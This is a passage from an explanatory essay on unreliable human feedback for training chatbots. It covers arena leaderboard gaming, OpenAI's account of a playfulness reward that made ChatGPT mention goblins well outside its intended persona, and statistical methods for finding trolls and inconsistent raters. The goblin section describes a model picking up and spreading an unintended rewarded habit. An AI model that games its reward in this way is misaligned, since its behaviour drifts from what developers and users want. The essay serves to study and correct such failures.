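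In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best result gains from luck alone. If all 27 versions were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high. If the versions also differed in tone, choosing the winner would select the tone that visitors liked best, even without a reward model.

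Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of arena data in their training data from 0% to 70% increased their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be real skill at the kinds of questions visitors ask, so it can't simply be attributed to style. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclose this. The arena's organisers accepted some of their criticisms but disputed some of their numbers.

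In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke, an engineer, gives his opinion on why arena visitors might prefer a style that people doing real work don't want. Strong models now give answers that are hard to tell apart on content, so a friendly tone or an extra list can decide the vote. When he asked in the arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in India, he got two long, detailed replies that emphasised different things, and he had no idea which was better. Someone trying to fix a program finds out which answer works, and cares less about how cheerful it was.

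This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require any visitor to have voted for fun. Emoji may amuse people, but they may also make an answer seem friendly or easy to read, and a long answer may look thorough. The Llama 4 case is therefore decent evidence that a developer can gain votes by adapting a model to the arena, but only weak evidence that people voted for the model because it amused them.

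LMArena changed its rules after the dispute. Under its policy, last updated in April 2026, it removes a model from the leaderboard if the public release differs from the tested version, and keeps it off until it can evaluate the model again. This protects leaderboard readers from a switch of models, but a developer can still release the emoji-filled version to everyone.

### The goblins

The third case is the only one in which a developer set out to reward playfulness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen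 by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. This time OpenAI noticed that many of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen the optional Nerdy personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others [(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)].

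The instructions could explain some of this, since a model told to be whimsical may well mention goblins. To see whether training had added to it, the investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas about half would be expected if the words made no difference to the reward. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but training can make a behaviour common even when its advantage in reward is small.

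OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. Yet as creature mentions increased under Nerdy during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. For example, if the rate under Nerdy had gone from 10 to 30 per thousand answers, a rate of 0.1 per thousand elsewhere would have gone to about 0.3. Mentions were still rare in the other answers, but there were so many of these answers that they contained a third of all goblin mentions.

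OpenAI describes a loop that could spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin.
2. The model writes more answers with goblins in them.
3. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers.
4. A model trained on the examples uses the word more readily.

The investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, ogres and pigeons. In mid-March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to keep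 them out.

This is good evidence that a reward for playfulness can affect answers far outside the setting it was meant for. A developer who rewards rude rice advice from a comedy character can't assume only that character will be rude. Storing the instruction with each label may not prevent this, because the reward in the Nerdy case was confined to one personality and the style still spread beyond it.

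The case gives almost no evidence about raters. OpenAI doesn't blame them, and it doesn't explain whether the Nerdy reward came from human choices or from a language model that judged how nerdy an answer was. If people supplied the labels and were asked which answer was more playful, those who picked the answer with a goblin were following their instructions. OpenAI writes that a single goblin could be harmless and even charming, so a rater who saw only one would have had little reason to object.

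The goblin references were also unusually easy to find, because OpenAI could count the word, trace it through the training data and delete the examples that contained it. The search still needed some judgment, since most of the references to frogs it found were legitimate. Searching for particular words would not reliably find a habit of sarcasm or mild insult, so a developer would have to recognise it from the meaning of each answer.

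## Finding unreliable raters and correcting for them

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by filtering answers that contained them out of its training data. A developer can also look for unreliable raters, then drop their labels, give those labels less weight or correct them. This works well against people who click at random and fairly well against some trolls, but much less well against raters who sincerely prefer insulting answers.

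### Questions with a known answer

The simplest check is to mix in comparisons whose right answers the developer already knows. A rater who guesses will get one right half the time, but only about 3 guessers in 100 will get five in a row right.

Ju and colleagues used this check on the crowdworkers who judged real chatbot conversations for their study of trolls. Each worker first had to pass a test with five conversations. The researchers then hid another conversation with a known answer among the real ones and discarded all work from anyone who got it wrong.

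A test question with a known answer shows whether a rater is reading and trying, but not whether their other labels are meaningful. Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters who pass attention checks still contradict themselves. A rater who always picks the funnier answer will also pass if neither test answer is funny.

A developer could write test pairs in which the worse answer is the funnier one, such as the two rice answers with an instruction to choose the safer advice. Every rater would need to know the relevant fact, or the test would also flag raters who chose the worse answer out of ignorance. This suggestion is untested, and a troll who recognises a test pair can answer it correctly to avoid detection.

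### Joke answers in surveys

Survey researchers often can't check responses against known answers, because only the respondent knows the truth. A teenager may claim a false identity or extreme drug use on an anonymous school questionnaire because it seems funny. Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, looks for pupils who claim several rare things that should be largely unrelated. He then checks how much the survey's conclusions change when he leaves out the pupils whose answers look most suspicious.

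A few jokers can distort the results for a small minority much more than the overall results, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 pupils fill in a questionnaire, 200 of them are joking, and 100 of the honest ones belong to a small minority. Half of the jokers claim to belong to it too. If 20% of honest pupils and 80% of jokers report heavy drinking, the figure for the whole school rises only from 20% to about 21%. The figure for the minority rises from 20% to 50%, because half of its apparent members are jokers.

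In *Why So Serious?*, Lopez and Hillygus (2018) apply similar reasoning to political surveys, where insincere respondents can make belief in false rumours look more common than it is.

Preference data have the same weakness. Trolls who make up 2% of raters barely affect the average label, but they could supply a large share of the labels on prompts that few other people write, such as toxic requests. The screening method is harder to apply to preference data, because a preference label contains no claim about the rater's life. It also flags honest people who really do have several rare traits.

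### Comparing each user with the rest

Ju and colleagues looked for trolls by comparing users' labels with each other. They trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones with only 200 labelled examples, about ten from each simulated user. Half the simulated users were trolls, and the researchers tried several types of troll. Crowdworkers had written the messages, some in ordinary language and others in disguise, such as insults without rude words.

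All but one of the filters they tested start in the same way. The software divides the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen. Repeating this for every part gives a prediction for each label. Disagreement between the prediction and the user's label is a sign of trouble, and the filters differ in what they do about it:

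- Per-example removal drops every label that the model disagrees with.
- Per-user removal drops all of a user's labels if the model disagrees with too many of them.
- The combined filter drops the worst users entirely, then drops the suspicious labels of everyone else.
- The weighted filter, which the researchers call soft PURR, judges each label partly by the user's record.

The weighted filter gives each labelled message x a score and removes those below a threshold:

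score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(the user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The setting α determines how much the message itself counts.

Suppose a user marks the message "You must be fun at funerals" as safe, while the model gives it a 55% probability of being unsafe. Then f, the probability the model gives the user's label, is 0.45. If the user is a helper (the paper's term for an honest user) whose other labels average 0.9, and α is 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.675. If the user is a troll whose other labels average 0.3, the score is 0.375. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps the helper's label and removes the troll's. If it used f alone, it would remove the label in both cases, because 0.45 is below the threshold.

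At α = 1 only the message counts, and at α = 0 only the user's record does. (The paper's comments on its test with real conversations have this the wrong way round. They would fit the version that Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe, which takes the message's own score and adds α times the user's other scores.)

The table shows how often the finished classifier was wrong on clean test messages, in per cent.

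| Who supplied half the labels | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Weighted | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trolls who reverse 80% of their labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| The same, using disguised messages | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Trolls who mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
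| Trolls who mark everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Lazy trolls who add random labels | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Trolls who send only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

With the standard trolls in the second row, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Perfect removal cut it to 8%, but was possible only because the researchers knew who the trolls were. Dropping whole users was less effective than dropping individual labels, because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly.

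The combined filter also removed many good examples. It caught 83% of the bad examples from the standard trolls, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. About 40% of the labels were wrong, so the filter probably removed around 60% of the data. Filtering was still worthwhile when half the users were trolls. When all of them were honest, it raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5%.

In the last row, every filter that used the user's record did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nobody in the data had labelled such disguised messages correctly, so the model had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels. That may not be the whole explanation, because per-user removal caught 63% of these trolls' examples without removing any honest ones, yet it produced the worst classifier in the table.

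This failure matters for arena votes because arena visitors write their own prompts. If most people who type toxic requests also vote for toxic answers, few other people will vote on those prompts. A filter that looks for disagreement between raters would then find little, and might mistake the occasional visitor who preferred the refusal for a troll.

### Trolls on a real chatbot

In August 2022, Meta put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could give any of its messages a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and had to pick a reason for a thumbs down. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' own messages to be bad. They judged 42% of those bad messages, or about 13% of all user messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

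Ju and colleagues tested their approach on 527 of these messages from 81 conversations. The weighted filter found the bad messages more accurately than a filter that used each message alone, because people who had been rude once tended to be rude again. But this test measured how well the filter spotted rude messages, and someone who is rude to a chatbot may still give it honest feedback.

Shuster and colleagues checked users' feedback by having crowdworkers judge chatbot messages that users had already rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The counting method makes the likes look worse than they were, because three crowdworkers judged each message and one dislike was enough to count it as disliked. If each crowdworker independently disliked a good message 10% of the time, 27% of good messages would be counted as disliked, which would account for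 nearly all the disagreement over likes.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first three and a half months of data. It defined a conversation as adversarial if Meta's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations met this definition. The table shows how often a majority of three crowdworkers rated the chatbot's messages as good.

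| What the user did with the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

A like is still a sign of quality in an adversarial conversation, but a weaker one. It raises the share of good messages by about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 in other conversations. Complaints that a message was off topic were at least as reliable in adversarial conversations as in others. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine. Removing everyone who goads a chatbot would therefore remove much useful feedback.

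They then trained reward models to predict whether a message was good. These models learned from ratings of single messages rather than pairs, unlike the reward models in earlier sections. One version used all 94,428 thumbs reactions, and another left out reactions from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' reactions, unfiltered | 80.7% |
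| Users' reactions, without the suspicious users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered reactions | 89.2% |

Filtering removed only about one error in fifteen. Labels from paid crowdworkers removed far more, even though there were only a quarter as many. This comparison favours the crowdworkers, however, because the test consisted of messages on which three crowdworkers all agreed. If users of the site liked a sillier chatbot than crowdworkers do, the test would count that taste as error, and removing the silliest users would look like an improvement.

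People rated 94.4% of the responses from the updated chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. Meta had changed several parts of the training at once, so it is hard to tell how much of this gain came from filtering.

### When trolls are the majority

All of these filters assume that most people are honest. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, tries to avoid that assumption by borrowing a method from exam marking, where several examiners grade each essay and some are stricter than others.

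In latent class analysis, several users label each message, and the software assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, A and B. It starts with a rough guess about which messages belong together and estimates how often each user labels messages in each group "safe". It then uses these rates to improve the grouping, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The software uses only the table of who gave each message which label, not the text of the messages.

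Suppose 70% of messages are in group A. A helper calls 95% of group A messages safe, and 5% of those in group B. Two trolls do roughly the reverse, calling 10% of group A safe and 90% of group B. A new message arrives, and the helper says "safe" while both trolls say "unsafe". The two explanations have these weights:

- Group A: 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.54
- Group B: 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00015

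The message almost certainly belongs to group A, although two of the three users said "unsafe". The trolls' votes strengthened this conclusion, because a person who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. If the two trolls had labelled at random, each vote would have contributed the same factor to both lines, and so would not have affected the result.

The labels alone can't show whether group A is the safe group or the unsafe one, because a few trolls among many helpers can produce the same table as a few helpers among many trolls. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, reasoning that a decent chatbot says more safe things than unsafe ones. The method therefore depends on the chatbot being mostly decent, not on most users being honest.

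Ilagan tested latent class analysis with simulated users. In each trial, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five users per message. In the hardest case, 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. A label was then correct only about 14% of the time, so a majority vote among five users would be right for about 2% of messages. Latent class analysis was highly accurate in this case and always beat the majority vote. When the trolls gave mostly random labels, latent class analysis was often inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the majority vote.

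The method needs a lot of labels. Each simulated user labelled about 20 messages. There must also be at least twice as many messages as users, and anyone who gives every message the same label has to be left out. These requirements rule out the average arena visitor, who votes fewer than three times, usually on a prompt that nobody else has seen. Ilagan did not compare the method with Ju and colleagues' filters.

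With preference labels, the two groups would be pairs in which the first answer is better and pairs in which the second is. If the software shuffles the order of the answers, the groups are about the same size, so there is no larger one to identify. A developer could probably solve this problem with a few pairs whose better answer is already known.

People who vote for jokes are a harder problem because they vote much like everyone else until a joke appears, instead of voting the opposite way from helpers. The analysis would probably classify them as helpers who make a few more mistakes.

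### Asking the same rater again

A developer can also compare raters with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests, each of which changes something that shouldn't affect a real preference:

- Temporal consistency compares a rater's judgments of the same item at different times.
- Framing consistency compares judgments of items that mean the same but use different words.
- Order consistency compares judgments of the same two answers in the opposite order.
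- Cross-item consistency checks whether a rater takes a similar position on several items that involve the same value.

They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100, they looked for raters who had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Of 683 such pairs, 136 were inconsistent. That count overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, and a person may reasonably give different scores to different answers.

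In 44 cases the prompt, answer and model were the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by hand. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference, as with the "Hello" exchange, and 14 to a preference the rater made up on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness and one like real but unsettled views. These categories are interpretations of pairs of scores, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

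To study framing, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. In three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms. But the average scores for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so raters as a group may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not.

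The paper's most striking result comes from another measure. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the same rater's scores

A low value means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The less consistent half of raters gave lower harm scores. According to the paper, removing these raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

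The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, as an appendix describes. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine these counts, since 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If so, excluding the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts, which is still a substantial effect for a step that many developers would regard as routine cleaning.

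It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. One of the paper's examples compares a story about children teasing a stray cat with one about them torturing it for days. A rater who scores the two differently will have more variance within the theme than one who gives both 95. The measure may therefore favour blanket disapproval over careful distinctions, which could partly explain why its "consistent" raters were stricter.

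Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by these measures would improve a reward model. The closest evidence is the small gain Xu and colleagues found, but it came from comparing users with each other rather than comparing each user with themselves.

Repeating some items to check whether raters give the same answers is cheap enough to try. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, so that each rater has at least 15 to 20 repeats. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. A rater who guesses between two answers would match at least 15 of 20 earlier choices only about 2% of the time. The method suits contracted workers, who may each give thousands of labels, but not people who vote only twice.

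### The rater who passes every check

Suppose a rater sincerely enjoys provocation and always votes for the answer that breaks a rule. The table shows how this rater would probably fare compared with one who guesses and a troll who reverses every label.

| Check | Guesser | Troll who reverses every label | Rater who sincerely rewards provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items | Fails | Fails, unless they spot the test | Passes if the items contain no provocation |
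| Repeating an item, or swapping the answers | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Similar items on the same value | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison with other users | Usually fails | Fails if trolls are a minority | Usually passes |
| Latent class analysis | Counts for little | Counts in reverse | Counts as a helper with a few errors |

Consistency tests can't catch this rater, whose preference is stable and doesn't depend on wording or order.

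Comparing a rater with other raters fails to reveal a taste for provocation because provocative answers are rare. Suppose 10 of a rater's 100 pairs include one. An ordinary rater disagrees with the model's predictions on about 25 of the 100 pairs. A rater who always picks the provocative answer disagrees on about a quarter of the other 90 pairs and on all 10 provocative ones, or about 33 in total. Roughly one ordinary rater in twenty would reach that number by chance. If most raters share the taste, the model will have learned it too, and picking provocative answers will agree with its predictions.

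A developer could do better by checking each kind of pair separately, using the feature-based methods described earlier to find the provocative answers. A rater who disagreed on all 10 of 10 provocative pairs would then stand out. But the check wouldn't show the rater's motive, since someone who merely dislikes refusals might vote the same way.

The repeat test could incidentally flag some votes cast out of amusement, because a joke is less funny the second time. A rater who first chose the rude rice answer might choose the plain one a week later. The test would count this change as unreliability, although the second vote may well better reflect what the rater wants from a chatbot.

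### How a developer could find the motive

Several research teams have tried the most direct approach, asking raters for their reasons, with mixed results. Raters' explanations in Community Alignment often mentioned features that the software had found in the answers, but Wu's participants usually didn't notice when he presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Stated reasons are useful clues, especially when many raters give the same one, but they are poor evidence of why a rater cast any single vote.

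For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgments, though they did not do this themselves. Interviews allow follow-up questions, which a text box does not, but a rater may be reluctant to admit to a paying client that they voted for an option because it was funny.

Raters can also judge the same pair under different instructions. Suppose a rater says the rude rice answer is better overall, then picks the plain one as safer and the rude one as more enjoyable. This rater knows which advice is right but gave more weight to enjoyment. If the rater also picks the rude answer as safer, the rater is probably wrong about rice. OpenAI's CoVal project collected two rankings from each person in this way, but for personal and social values, not humour.

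With random assignment, a developer could even estimate how common the motive is. One group chooses the safer answer, a second the more enjoyable one, and a third simply the better one. If the third group's votes are a mixture of the two motives, then

m = (P_safer − P_better) / (P_safer − P_enjoyable)

where each P is the share of that group choosing the plain answer, and m is the share of ordinary votes that follow enjoyment. If the shares are 90%, 76% and 20%, m is 0.14/0.70, or 20%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that people follow their instructions and that no third motive is involved. It would also give an estimate only for the group, without showing which raters voted for fun.

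The same limit applies to the randomised audience design described earlier, in which some people vote privately and others publicly. If the rude answer won 40% of private votes and 55% of public ones, the audience must have changed the choices of at least 15 people in 100, but the developer couldn't tell which people. This design has worked for music downloads but has only been proposed for chatbot answers.

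### Whose taste a filter removes

Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority removes people with uncommon tastes along with trolls. In Community Alignment, for example, dropping everyone who often disagreed with the majority's choice of format would remove many raters who preferred paragraphs to lists, although they had followed the instructions and judged honestly.

Latent class analysis could even reverse the votes of a minority who consistently preferred answers that most people disliked, because it might classify them as diligent trolls. The reward model would then learn the opposite of their preferences. Reversing labels makes sense when there is a right answer, such as whether a message is a threat, but not when people are stating a taste.

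There is limited evidence on which raters a consistency filter would remove. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, race, education and politics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so their filter probably wouldn't exclude one demographic group more than others. It would still exclude people with more permissive views about harm, and a developer who checked only the remaining raters' demographics wouldn't notice.

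There is still a good argument for filtering. Keeping every label lets trolls and guessers decide some outcomes, which is also unfair to minorities. Insincere answers harm small groups most, as with the pupils in the survey, because a few jokers can outnumber them.

Instead of removing doubtful raters, a developer can give their labels less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score. A score based on disagreement with other raters would still reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes, though less than removing them would. A score based on factual questions with known answers would be easier to defend.

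A developer can reject a rater's labels on one subject and keep them on others. Someone who keeps choosing the answer that says cooked rice lasts two weeks, when told to pick the safer advice, shouldn't supply labels about food safety. The same person may be an excellent judge of which joke is funnier, and deleting all their labels would discard those useful judgments too.
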